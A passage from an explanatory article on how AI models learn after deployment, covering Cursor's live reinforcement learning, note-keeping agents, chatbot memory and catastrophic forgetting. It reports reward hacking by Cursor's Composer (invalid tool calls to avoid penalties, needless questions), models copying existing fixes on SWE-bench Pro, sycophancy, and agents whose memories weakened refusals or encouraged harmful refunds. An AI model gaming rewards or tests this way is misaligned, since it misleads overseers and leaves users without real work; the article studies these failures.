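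GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back more against delusional ideas. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, but it missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. The improvement can't be credited to any one change in how OpenAI used ratings.

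Sycophancy persists in other chatbots too. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of Claude's conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, according to figures the software developer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026.

Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder. By mid-October 2025 Altman was promising a friendlier ChatGPT, and customers can now choose its personality. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

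## Cursor's coding models, updated several times a day

OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings in an occasional update to GPT-4o. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI that became Grok Build in November 2026, has used its customers' reactions to change its models' weights several times a day. Two posts on the company's blog describe this training. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) covers Tab, which suggests the next small edit while a programmer types. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) covers Composer, an agent that takes a written request, then reads files, runs commands and changes the code itself.

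### When to suggest nothing

Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. If the model is confident enough, it shows a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so it is best to show nothing when the code doesn't indicate what the programmer will do next, which sometimes happens and which even a perfect model couldn't overcome.

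One way to do this is with a filter. According to a 2022 analysis that Jain cites, GitHub Copilot, a competing product, used a small separate model to compute a score from 11 features of the situation, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed no suggestion. Cursor instead wanted Tab itself to learn when not to make a suggestion, since the model already contained a lot of information about code.

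Jain illustrates the method with a simple reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

With a 40% chance of acceptance, the expected reward is 0.30 − 0.15 = +0.15, so the suggestion is worth showing. With a 10% chance, it is 0.075 − 0.225 = −0.15, so showing nothing is better. At 25%, showing the suggestion and showing nothing are equally good. Engineers who wanted a more cautious model could set the rewards at 0.5 and −0.5, which would move the threshold to 50%.

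The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and the possibility that Tab will jump to another place in the code and suggest more edits there. Cursor has not published the formula.

### The policy gradient

Tab has no correct answer to learn from, so it learns from whether the user pressed a key to accept its suggestion. That response can't be differentiated directly with respect to the model's weights, so policy gradient methods use it to adjust the probabilities of the model's actions.

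A policy is a rule for choosing actions, in this case the Tab model. The state s is the user's code, and the action a is a particular suggestion or none. The policy gives each action a probability π(a | s, θ), which depends on the weights θ. If R(s, a) is the reward and J(θ) the average reward, the policy gradient theorem states that

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)]

The term ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would make the action more likely. Multiplying it by the reward makes accepted suggestions more likely and rejected ones less likely. The average of this product over many requests, written E, is the direction in which the average reward rises fastest. The program can estimate it using only the model's actions, their probabilities and the users' responses.

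Suppose a single adjustable number sets how often Tab shows a certain suggestion. If users accept it 40 times out of 100, each acceptance gives an upward push of 0.75 and each of the 60 rejections gives a downward push of 0.25. The total is 30 − 15 = 15 upward, so Tab will show the suggestion more often. If users accept it only 10 times, the total is 15 downward, so Tab will show it less often.

The formula holds only for on-policy data, which come from actions taken by the current version of the model. Suppose an update makes Tab show the suggestion 10% of the time instead of 50%. The old records now contain five times too many showings, so training on them again would push five times too hard against showing it. They also contain no reactions to suggestions that only the new version makes.

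Cursor therefore has to release each version to its users before it can calculate the next step. In September 2025, releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours. That is slower than the one-minute updates of ByteDance's recommender but very fast for a language model.

The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the improvement was mostly that they saw fewer unwanted ones. As a hypothetical example, if the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new model would make 79 and users would still accept about 30, so rejections would fall from 70 to about 49.

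### Composer's five-hour cycle

Developers usually train coding agents in simulation. They give the model a copy of a software project and a task, let it work, and reward it if the result passes a check. Jackson and colleagues say this works very well because a computer is much easier to simulate than a robot's physical surroundings. The user is harder to simulate, and a second model that plays the user introduces its own errors.

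Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, explains in Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can also sometimes detect that its environment is simulated and try tricks that earn more reward there.

Real-time reinforcement learning, as Cursor calls it, uses real sessions instead. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version of Composer, and software converts the users' responses into rewards. The training program uses these rewards to calculate how to adjust all the model's weights. Cursor then runs automatic tests on the new version, including CursorBench, which it built because public benchmarks often don't reflect developers' real work. If the tests show no significant loss of ability, Cursor releases the new version to users through Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses a model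 for them, and the cycle starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data on-policy or close to it. Jackson and colleagues say that with older data, training would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data, the rewards are noisy, so Cursor needs large batches to make progress.

Live training is also expensive because, according to Cassano, many of the training chips stand idle while Cursor waits for fresh data. In simulation, the developers can have the model attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts, whereas a user's request normally produces only one. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for the training, adds that a failed attempt in live use lets down a customer, while in simulation it just wastes some computing time.

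For these reasons Composer learns to reason and use tools before release. Cassano says live training cannot create a good model from scratch, because people would stop using a bad one, leaving no feedback to learn from. Dzhulgakov describes live training as an extra improvement to a model that is already good.

### Small gains and missing details

Jackson and colleagues report the following results for Composer 1.5, from A/B tests:

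| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edits stay in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (time spent waiting) | −10.3% |

The improvements are modest. For example, if 80% of edits had stayed in the code before, a relative gain of 2.28% would raise that to about 82%. Small gains can still matter to a company with many users, and repeated cycles could add to them. But the post doesn't give the starting levels, number of users, length of the test or margin of error, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the results.

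The post also doesn't make clear whether Cursor used the same measures as rewards. If it did, one would expect the training to improve them somewhat, even if the code got worse in ways they don't capture. When the podcast's host asked about the reward signal for Composer 2, Cassano would not discuss it.

Cursor has left out important information before. It launched Composer 2 without mentioning that the model was based on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Users found out, and one of Cursor's founders called the omission "a miss", according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026).

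### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Jackson and colleagues are more open about what went wrong. They describe two cases of reward hacking in live training. In both, Composer avoided penalties without doing better work.

The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer learnt to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn it a negative reward.

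The learning rule can produce this behaviour without the model planning it. If success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer succeeds at a certain kind of task 20% of the time, a valid attempt earns −0.6 on average. Training then makes valid attempts less likely. The probabilities of all actions must add up to 100%, so actions that aren't penalised, including broken calls, become more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how the company discovered the problem.

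The second hack was harder to recognise because asking a clarifying question is often the right response to an ambiguous request. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it learnt to avoid penalties by asking questions when an edit was risky. Because of a quirk in the reward, asking another question never became worse than editing, so the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward until the editing rate was stable.

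Tab's reward deliberately includes a similar way to avoid a penalty, since showing no suggestion earns 0. This works for Tab because a programmer who gets no suggestion just keeps typing. But someone who asks Composer to fix a bug and gets a series of questions has lost time and still has the bug.

### The faults that users notice

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because the model can exploit weaknesses anywhere in the product, from how Cursor collects data to how it calculates the reward. But they argue that cheating is also more likely to be caught. In simulation, a model that cheats simply gets a higher score. Real users object because they want their work done, and their objections in effect report each attempted hack as a bug.

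Their two examples give this argument little support. Cursor caught the excessive questions by monitoring, and the post does not mention complaints. Cursor was also discarding the examples in which users encountered broken tool calls, so those users' reactions could not correct the model. Jackson and colleagues also say, correctly, that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want, but reward hacking occurs because the reward fails to capture it.

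Users can object only to faults they notice, and when Jackson and colleagues wrote, Composer was getting its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Suppose it writes a login page that works but stores passwords without protection. The user tries the page, keeps the code and sends no dissatisfied follow-up, so both measures count the edit as a success. If someone steals the passwords a year later, the feedback from that session will already have shaped the model's weights. Users may even reward a fault they enjoy, as they did with GPT-4o's flattery.

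Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks, with users returning only every few hours or less often. They argue that feedback will then be rarer but more informative, because users will judge a complete result. But users will see less of how the agent produced it. ITmedia's *SpaceX傘下のAIコーディングツール「Cursor」が「Grok Build」に刷新* (2026) reports that the product's new interface can manage tens to hundreds of agents in parallel, and nobody can read that many agents' code closely.

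Cheating in simulation can also be detected. For its next model, Composer 2.5, Cursor created exercises by deleting features from software projects and asking the model to rebuild them. In one case, the model found a leftover file from a code-checking program and used it to recover part of what Cursor had deleted. In another, it reconstructed missing code from a compiled program. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says AI monitoring tools found these tricks.

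Cursor later built an agent to inspect models' work on SWE-bench Pro, a public test of software engineering. In 63% of the tasks that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max solved, the model had looked up the existing fix instead of working one out. When Cursor blocked access to the projects' history and restricted the internet, that model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. This supports Cursor's claim that a benchmark can hide cheating, but Cursor found the cheating by closely inspecting what the models did, which is possible with or without live users.

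### What acceptance leaves out

The acceptance rate can be a poor guide to what helps users, even when they know exactly what they are accepting. GitHub designed the original Copilot to maximise this rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that emphasising it too much can favour many short, simple suggestions.

Suppose users accept a closing bracket 90% of the time and a 300-character function 30% of the time. Under Jain's simplified reward, the bracket earns an average of 0.65 and the function only 0.05, even though the bracket saves the user an average of 0.9 characters of typing and the function saves 90. Cursor's real reward for Tab takes size into account, which presumably reduces this mismatch, but the published results do not include the length of accepted suggestions.

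GitHub also began to optimise for other measures, including the number of characters that users accept and keep. With its new model, this number rose by 20% and the acceptance rate rose by 12%. But an early version of the training favoured length too much, and the model padded its suggestions with comments, which are notes in the code that the computer ignores. GitHub then penalised unnecessary comments.

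GitHub's release process is also slower than Cursor's, and most of it would not fit into a five-hour cycle. GitHub's developers try out a new model in their daily work, and experts in particular programming languages help improve it. GitHub then runs an A/B test and releases the model only if the improvements are statistically significant.

### After SpaceX bought Cursor

It is unclear whether the five-hour cycle still runs. Cassano described it as current practice shortly after the launch of Composer 2, but Cursor's May 2026 account of Composer 2.5 does not mention it. The company attributes the model's improvement partly to 25 times more synthetic tasks and partly to a new way of correcting individual mistakes.

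A reward given at the end of a long session hardly reflects one wrong tool call among hundreds. In the new method, Cursor inserts a short hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point where the mistake happened and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model to produce those probabilities without the hint.

Composer 2.5 starts from the same Kimi checkpoint as Composer 2. If Cursor repeated the training from that point, the new weights would lack what Composer 2 had learned from live users, unless the company reused that data.

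SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). Exame's *Cursor vira Grok Build* (2026) puts the implied value at $60 billion and reports that the two companies' product and model teams have merged. SpaceX's AI division had already released Grok 4.5, the first model it trained with Cursor (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes a more conventional process for the next version, with curated data followed by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that Cursor continued to offer other companies' models when it became Grok Build on 30 November.

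Live training depends on access to users' work. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* states that the company does not train on customers' data if they turn on Privacy Mode. If they turn it off, Cursor may store their code, prompts and actions in the editor and use them to train its models. People choose the setting when they create an account, and Martisiute (2026) admits in *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide* to allowing training by accident.

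Under these terms, the models can learn only from people who have Privacy Mode off. Companies with confidential code have a strong reason to turn it on, so the models may adapt less well to how those companies work.

The purchase also makes it unclear which models the data may train. In May, Cursor wrote that it and SpaceXAI were training a much larger model with their "combined data", but did not say whether this included users' code. Four days after the purchase closed, Constantin (2026) reported in *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing* that Cursor had turned on a new code-hosting service for paying customers without publishing terms for the data in it. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* describes a concern that Cursor's engineers raised before the deal closed, though the fact that staff investigated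 does not establish that any such data reached SpaceX. A customer who turns on Privacy Mode can keep future sessions out of training, but the setting cannot remove what a model has learnt from earlier ones.

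## Agents that learn by keeping notes while their weights stay fixed

Cursor's customers cannot remove what a model has already learnt from their sessions, because those lessons are stored in its weights. An agent that learns by keeping notes stores its lessons in external memory instead, and its weights stay fixed.

An agent whose weights stay fixed can still improve, because software copies useful notes from earlier tasks into its context window. The language models in the pricing experiments did this on a small scale with their files of plans and insights.

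Two systems from autumn 2025, Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) and ReasoningBank, turn this into a general method. In both, the agent attempts a task, a model judges the attempt and extracts a lesson, and software stores the lesson for later tasks. ACE collects its lessons in one long playbook, while ReasoningBank retrieves only the lessons from the most similar past task.

### A playbook edited one entry at a time

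*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among three roles. The Generator attempts the task. The Reflector reads the record of the attempt and identifies what helped and what went wrong. The Curator turns these findings into short playbook entries. In the main tests, DeepSeek-V3.1 filled all three roles, so the Generator could not have been picking up knowledge from a stronger model.

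Each entry contains one strategy, fact or common mistake, along with an identifier and counters for how often the Generator found it helpful or harmful. Ordinary code, not a language model, adds entries, updates the counters and removes entries that closely resemble others.

Such careful editing is meant to prevent a failure that Zhang and colleagues call context collapse. In an earlier method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, the model rewrites all its notes after each task. They ran this method on AppWorld, a test in which agents operate simulated apps such as email. After 60 steps, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it scored without notes. When notes are stored as separate entries, a bad edit damages only one entry.

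Zhang and colleagues argue that language models, unlike people, do better with long, detailed notes than with concise ones, though they accept that some tasks, such as a game with a fixed strategy, may need only one rule. In *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), an agent revises the note-taking method itself. The resulting notes ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task, and the paper reports that this approach performed better than earlier methods while using fewer tokens.

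### One lesson, from mistake to reuse

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a simulated online shop. A customer asked for the date of her first purchase. Without memory, the agent looked at a table headed "Recent Orders" and gave the date of the latest order. When it had memory, the agent used an earlier lesson, opened the full order history and found the right date.

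Such a lesson could arise if the agent was earlier asked how much the customer had spent in a year and added up only the recent orders. The model would then read the record of this attempt and judge whether it succeeded, without seeing the correct answer. It would notice that the agent never opened the full history, mark the attempt as a failure, and write up to three lessons. One would have the title "Check the complete history", a one-sentence description, and a few sentences advising the agent to open the full list before answering questions about a customer's past.

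The software stores this lesson with the original question, the record of the attempt and an embedding that represents the question's meaning. When the customer asks about her first purchase, the software compares the new question's embedding with the stored ones. The question about yearly spending is the closest match, so the software adds the lessons stored with it to the agent's instructions. At each step the agent must state whether it will use them. After the agent answers, the model judges this attempt too and may add another lesson, perhaps about sorting orders by date.

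The weak point is the judge, which was right only 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks. If it had accepted the wrong yearly total, the agent might have stored a recommendation to rely on recent orders and then repeated the mistake. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of varying accuracy and found that the agent's success rates were similar with judges that were right 70% to 90% of the time, and highest with a perfect judge.

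The agent completed more of the shopping tasks when it recorded lessons from failures as well as successes. It completed 39.0% without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes only, and 49.7% with lessons from both. When it attempted each task five times and compared the attempts to extract better lessons, the success rate of a randomly chosen attempt rose to 53.0%. Extra computation on one task does lead to learning here, because the agent keeps the lessons for the next task.

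### Gains over the same model without notes

The table compares each model with and without notes. In every row the agent learnt as it worked through the test, without seeing the correct answers.

| Method | Test | Model | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | AppWorld | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 42.4% | 56.1% |
| ACE | Financial analysis | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 69.1% | 72.9% |
| ReasoningBank | WebArena | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% |
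| ReasoningBank | WebArena | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% |
| ReasoningBank | WebArena | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 46.3% |
| ReasoningBank | SWE-bench Verified | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 38.8% |
| ReasoningBank | SWE-bench Verified | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 57.4% |

WebArena has tasks on websites such as shops and forums, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems in real software projects. The AppWorld score rose further, to 59.5%, when ACE first built a playbook on training tasks.

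With the notes, Gemini 2.5 Flash also needed fewer steps on WebArena, averaging 8.3 per task instead of 9.7. In one case, it took 10 steps instead of 29 to find and buy a pair of men's shoes. Judging the attempts and writing the lessons used extra tokens, but the shorter attempts offset some of them, and total token use rose by about 4%.

Notes help less when the agent can't tell whether it succeeded. In AppWorld the agent writes code, and a crash is a clear sign of failure. The financial test included a task of labelling figures in a company's accounts, where a wrong label can look as plausible as the right one. Without the correct answers, ACE's notes reduced accuracy on this task from 70.7% to 67.3%. When the Reflector saw the correct answer after each question, accuracy rose to 76.7%.

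Lessons also carried over poorly to very different websites. In the part of the Mind2Web test that uses unfamiliar kinds of site, ReasoningBank raised the share of tasks that Gemini 2.5 Flash completed without any error from 1.0% to only 1.6%.

### Missed, conflicting and costly notes

ReasoningBank retrieves a lesson only if the new task resembles the one it came from. If the earlier question in the shop had been about a missing parcel, the system might not have retrieved the advice to check the full history. Retrieving more lessons doesn't easily fix this, because it can lower the success rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 49.7% of the shopping tasks with lessons from one past task, but 46.0%, 45.5% and 44.4% with lessons from two, three and four. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the additional lessons introduce conflicts or noise.

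Conflicting lessons are likely to accumulate because ReasoningBank adds new lessons without merging or deleting old ones. If the shop moves its order history to another page, the old directions stay in ReasoningBank beside the new ones. Ouyang and colleagues deliberately kept this step simple to isolate the effect of the lessons' content, and they suggest merging and forgetting lessons as future improvements.

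A lesson can also become relevant only partway through a task. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) therefore uses a second model as a memory agent, which runs at every step and can insert a reminder into the next input of the model doing the task.

A frozen model has to process its notes again for every task. Gradient Flow's *Continual Learning Is Arriving in Pieces* points out that companies pay for this each time. Providers can reduce the cost by caching, or saving the results of processing text the model has already read. When Zhang and colleagues tested ACE with GPT-5.1, 91.8% of the input tokens came from the cache, which cut the bill for input by 82.6%. Cached notes still take up space in the context window.

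Some skills are hard to write down. An experienced insurance clerk may sense that a claim is suspicious without being able to list the signs, so an agent that reads her instructions gets only part of what she knows. Gradient Flow argues that such expertise lies in repeated examples, corrections and subtle judgments. Notes can include examples, but only as many as fit. Some start-ups are therefore trying to move frequently used knowledge from the notes into the weights.

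### Tests over longer sequences

An agent that does well on its hundredth task may have learnt from the first 99, or the hundredth may be easy. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends running the same agent on matched tasks, once with its accumulated experience and once after a reset. It also suggests comparing the agent's notes with its complete, unedited history. If the agent does no better with the notes, selecting and organising lessons has added nothing, and the benefit may come from having more text.

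*AhaBench* (2026) gives models the same test after different experiences. Its three settings imitate long collaborations between a person and an AI system. Experience clearly helped some models. Qwen 3.6 Plus gained the most, scoring 12.57 points higher than on the same stories without prior experience. But every model lost much of its gain once it stopped receiving hints, so part of the apparent learning depended on continued guidance.

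Final scores can also hide an uneven record, which matters to anyone who relies on an agent every day. In one of AhaBench's simulated years, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro finished $495 ahead, but its average over the year was −$10 because it recovered late. Another model, Hy3 Preview, made a profit on average but completed only one of its five runs.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, points out that the software around a model determines how the agent keeps and reuses experience. A good result therefore depends on both the model and the software, and the same model may learn much less in another product.

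### What the main assistants remember

Consumer chatbots also keep notes, mostly about the user. As of late 2026, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists the sources that the feature can draw on, depending on the user's plan and region: past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. The newer version of the feature continually updates a broad summary, while the older one keeps a list of separate items.

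Users can read and correct the summary, but it doesn't include everything that ChatGPT can draw on. An answer may come with a list of its sources, which can also be incomplete. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but doesn't delete the original. To remove a fact completely, a user has to delete the saved memory, the chat where it first came up, and any other copies in files or connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. On personal accounts, it may also use chats and remembered information to improve its models if the user has that setting on, so notes can influence the weights.

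Claude's memory is easier to inspect. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves information by topic during the conversation, and users can open, edit or delete each topic. By default it does not store sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics. It never stores some details, including government ID numbers and immigration status, even if the user asks. Users can pause the memory, which keeps the existing notes, or reset it, which permanently deletes them. But deleting a chat does not delete the memories that came from it. (A few organisations still have an older version, which summarises conversations every 24 hours.)

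Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a company's old name, which a user can correct once so that all later conversations use the new one. An error that nobody corrects also carries over into later conversations.

Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains how users can add, edit and delete saved facts, such as that they don't own a car. A separate setting lets Gemini draw on past chats. It was on by default when Google introduced it, but users can turn it off.

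Remembering that someone is a vegetarian is useful, but it's a more modest kind of learning than finding a better way to do a task. OpenAI evaluates ChatGPT's memory by whether it carries context forward, follows preferences and stays current. A note about a party "next Saturday", for example, is out of date once that Saturday has passed. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8% between 2025 and 2026, adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and long-term accuracy from 52.2% to 75.1%.

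### How experience can make an agent less safe

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents become less safe while they learn to do ordinary tasks better. They examined changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (how it combines several calls to a model).

One experiment on memory used a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and wrote notes summarising its strategies. It was then asked to write harmful software, with and without those notes in its context. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the notes and 54.4% with them, and the share it fulfilled rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The weights were identical in both conditions. But the notes also made the prompt longer and filled it with coding advice, which alone may have made the model more inclined to write code. So the experiment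 shows that adding the notes weakened refusals, but not that the agent had learnt anything harmful from its experience.

In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories of past actions and ratings in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and gave them to seven models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the models acted unsafely without the histories. With them, leading models chose, in more than 60% of cases, actions that had earned good ratings before but harmed the user or the company. One medical agent offered only reassurance and breathing exercises to a user who had been shot. The researchers wrote the histories by hand, so this rate does not show how often an agent's real experience would mislead it.

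In another experiment, a customer service agent based on Qwen2.5-72B built up its own history over 100 simulated rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60 and then suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. OpenAI's thumbs-up reward had a similar weakness, but here a single rating changed the agent's behaviour without a training run.

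The other changes caused problems as well:

- Workflow: software that optimised a Qwen2.5-72B agent for coding reduced its refusals of harmful requests from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow generated three answers and tended to select the most detailed, which could also be the most harmful.
- Tools: eight models wrote tools for one task and reused them in a second, security-sensitive task. On average, 65.5% of these second attempts were unsafe, from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. When six models had to decide whether to adopt outside code with hidden malicious parts, even the most cautious refused only 7.28% of the time.
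- Weights: models with 7 to 70 billion parameters became less safe after training on tasks they had generated themselves.

The tool results show that agents do a poor job of checking the tools they add for themselves. They don't measure a decline in safety, since there was no earlier, safer version for comparison.

Simple warnings helped somewhat. When the researchers told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions, it refused 66.9% of harmful requests, up from 54.4% but far below the original 99.4%. A similar warning reduced unsafe actions in the hand-written cases from 71.8% to 51.4%. No attacker tampered with the memory in these experiments, but outsiders can also plant false memories that influence an agent long afterward.

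### Reading and removing a bad lesson

The best argument for notes, despite these results, is that people can inspect them. ACE's entries have identifiers, and ReasoningBank keeps the record of the attempt behind each lesson, so an operator can trace bad advice to its origin and delete it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that experts could remove outdated or incorrect entries, and that companies could delete information when privacy law requires it. Gradient Flow expects many companies to adopt note-keeping first, for similar reasons, and often to have a person approve each change.

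In the refund case, Shao and colleagues could find the cause in the logs, and an operator could have deleted the record of that refund. By contrast, after one self-trained model became less safe, additional safety training raised its safe rate only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

But someone has to recognise the bad note before deleting it. "Customers who get refunds give high ratings" is true and ordinary, so a reviewer might well approve it. The coding agent's strategies came from fixing bugs in ordinary software, so there may not have been a single harmful entry to delete.

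## Language models that change their weights in use

Because notes take up context and the model has to reread them for every task, researchers are looking for ways to move such lessons into the weights while a model is in service. *Continual Learning Exam* covers both kinds of learning with one rule:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θₙ stands for the model's weights, sₙ for whatever the agent stores outside them, eₙ for its latest experience and Uₙ for the learning procedure. ACE and ReasoningBank change only sₙ. Changing the weights can damage abilities the model already has.

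### Why new training erases old skills

Catastrophic forgetting happens because a network uses the same weights for many tasks. A gradient step on new material changes those weights to lower the loss on that material, without accounting for the effect on other tasks.

For example, suppose a network has two weights, w₁ and w₂, both equal to 1. It has learnt a task that requires w₁ = 1 and doesn't use w₂. A new task requires w₁ + w₂ = 4, with the loss ½(w₁ + w₂ − 4)². The slope of this loss is the same for both weights, so gradient descent raises them equally until both reach 2. The network now does the new task perfectly, but w₁ is wrong for the old one.

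Once w₁ rises above 1, the old task's gradient would push it back down, but the training program never calculates that gradient because it no longer uses the old data. Yet w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3 would solve both tasks. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues argue in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) that large networks probably have such solutions too, since many different settings of the weights perform equally well, but it is difficult to get training to find one.

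### Replaying old data and protecting old weights

The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. In the two-weight network, training on both tasks together leads to w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3. But the developer has to keep the old data, and the amount to store and replay grows with every task. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) adds that modern language models go through several rounds of training, so it is hard to choose a mixture that preserves what each round taught.

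Kirkpatrick and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, proposed a method that needs no old data once the old task is finished. Elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most to the old task. While the network learns task B after task A, the training program minimises

L(θ) = Lᴮ(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢᴬ)²

Lᴮ is the ordinary loss on task B. θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θᵢᴬ is its value at the end of task A. Fᵢ measures how important that weight was to task A, and λ sets how much the old task counts compared with the new one. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back toward its old value, and the spring is stiffer for weights that were more important to task A.

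Fᵢ comes from the Fisher information matrix. Near the end of training on task A, it approximates how sharply the loss would curve upward if weight i moved. In the two-weight network, F is 1 for w₁ and 0 for w₂, so w₁ stays at 1 and w₂ can rise to 3. If both weights were held equally strongly, with F = 1 and λ = 10, both would stop at about 1.17. The network would still perform the old task almost as well, but the sum would reach only 2.33 instead of 4.

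Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same result when they trained a network to recognise handwritten digits. Each new task shuffled the pixels of every image in its own fixed order. The network forgot earlier tasks when there was no penalty on changing its weights, and couldn't learn new ones properly when the penalty was equal for every weight. With elastic weight consolidation, it learned the new tasks and remembered the earlier ones, and its errors rose only modestly as tasks accumulated.

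They also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, one game at a time, with some returns to earlier games. An agent could earn at most one point per game, by playing at human level. Agents without the penalty never learnt to play more than one game at once, so their total stayed below one. Agents with the penalty learnt several. These agents also had a separate short-term store of experience for each game, so the penalty was not solely responsible for the improvement.

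Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the study in a paper with the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They again found much less forgetting on digit tasks, though learning was slightly slower. Both papers used networks far smaller than a modern language model. The method also has to store an old value and an importance score for every weight it protects.

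### Changing only a few weights

Lin and colleagues, mostly at Meta, tried to keep new facts from interfering with old ones by choosing which weights to train. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, they replaced part of one layer with a memory layer, a table of a million slots. Each slot holds a list of trainable numbers, and the model uses at most 128 slots for each token.

Training every slot that the model consults still causes forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore look for slots that are specific to the new material. They first record which slots the model uses on 1,000 batches of ordinary text. When new material arrives, each slot gets the score

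(its share of all lookups on the new material) × ln[(1,000 + 1) / (b + 1)]

where b is the number of ordinary batches that used it. A slot that appeared in 999 ordinary batches has a second factor of about 0.001. For a slot that appeared in nine, the factor is about 4.6. The training program changes only the highest-scoring slots and leaves the rest of the model alone. For single facts, 500 slots out of the million were enough.

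The researchers then taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, filling each batch with paraphrases of a single fact. To measure forgetting, they tested the model on separate general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% when training changed all the weights, by 71% with a LoRA adapter and by 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning. The adapter may have given so little protection because it acts on every input, even though it contains few numbers.

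Each method was tested with the optimiser (the program that turns gradients into weight changes) that suited it best, so the sparse method used a different one from the others. When all the methods used the same optimiser, the sparse method still caused less forgetting, though by a smaller margin. The tests covered facts and documents, so they don't show whether the method could teach a model a new skill, which may not fit into a few hundred slots.

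Most existing models have no memory layers. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to already-trained models and also reports fast learning with minimal forgetting. It tests a second way to score the slots. With this method, models retained their old abilities better when the new material gave only a weak training signal.

### Training on the model's own answers

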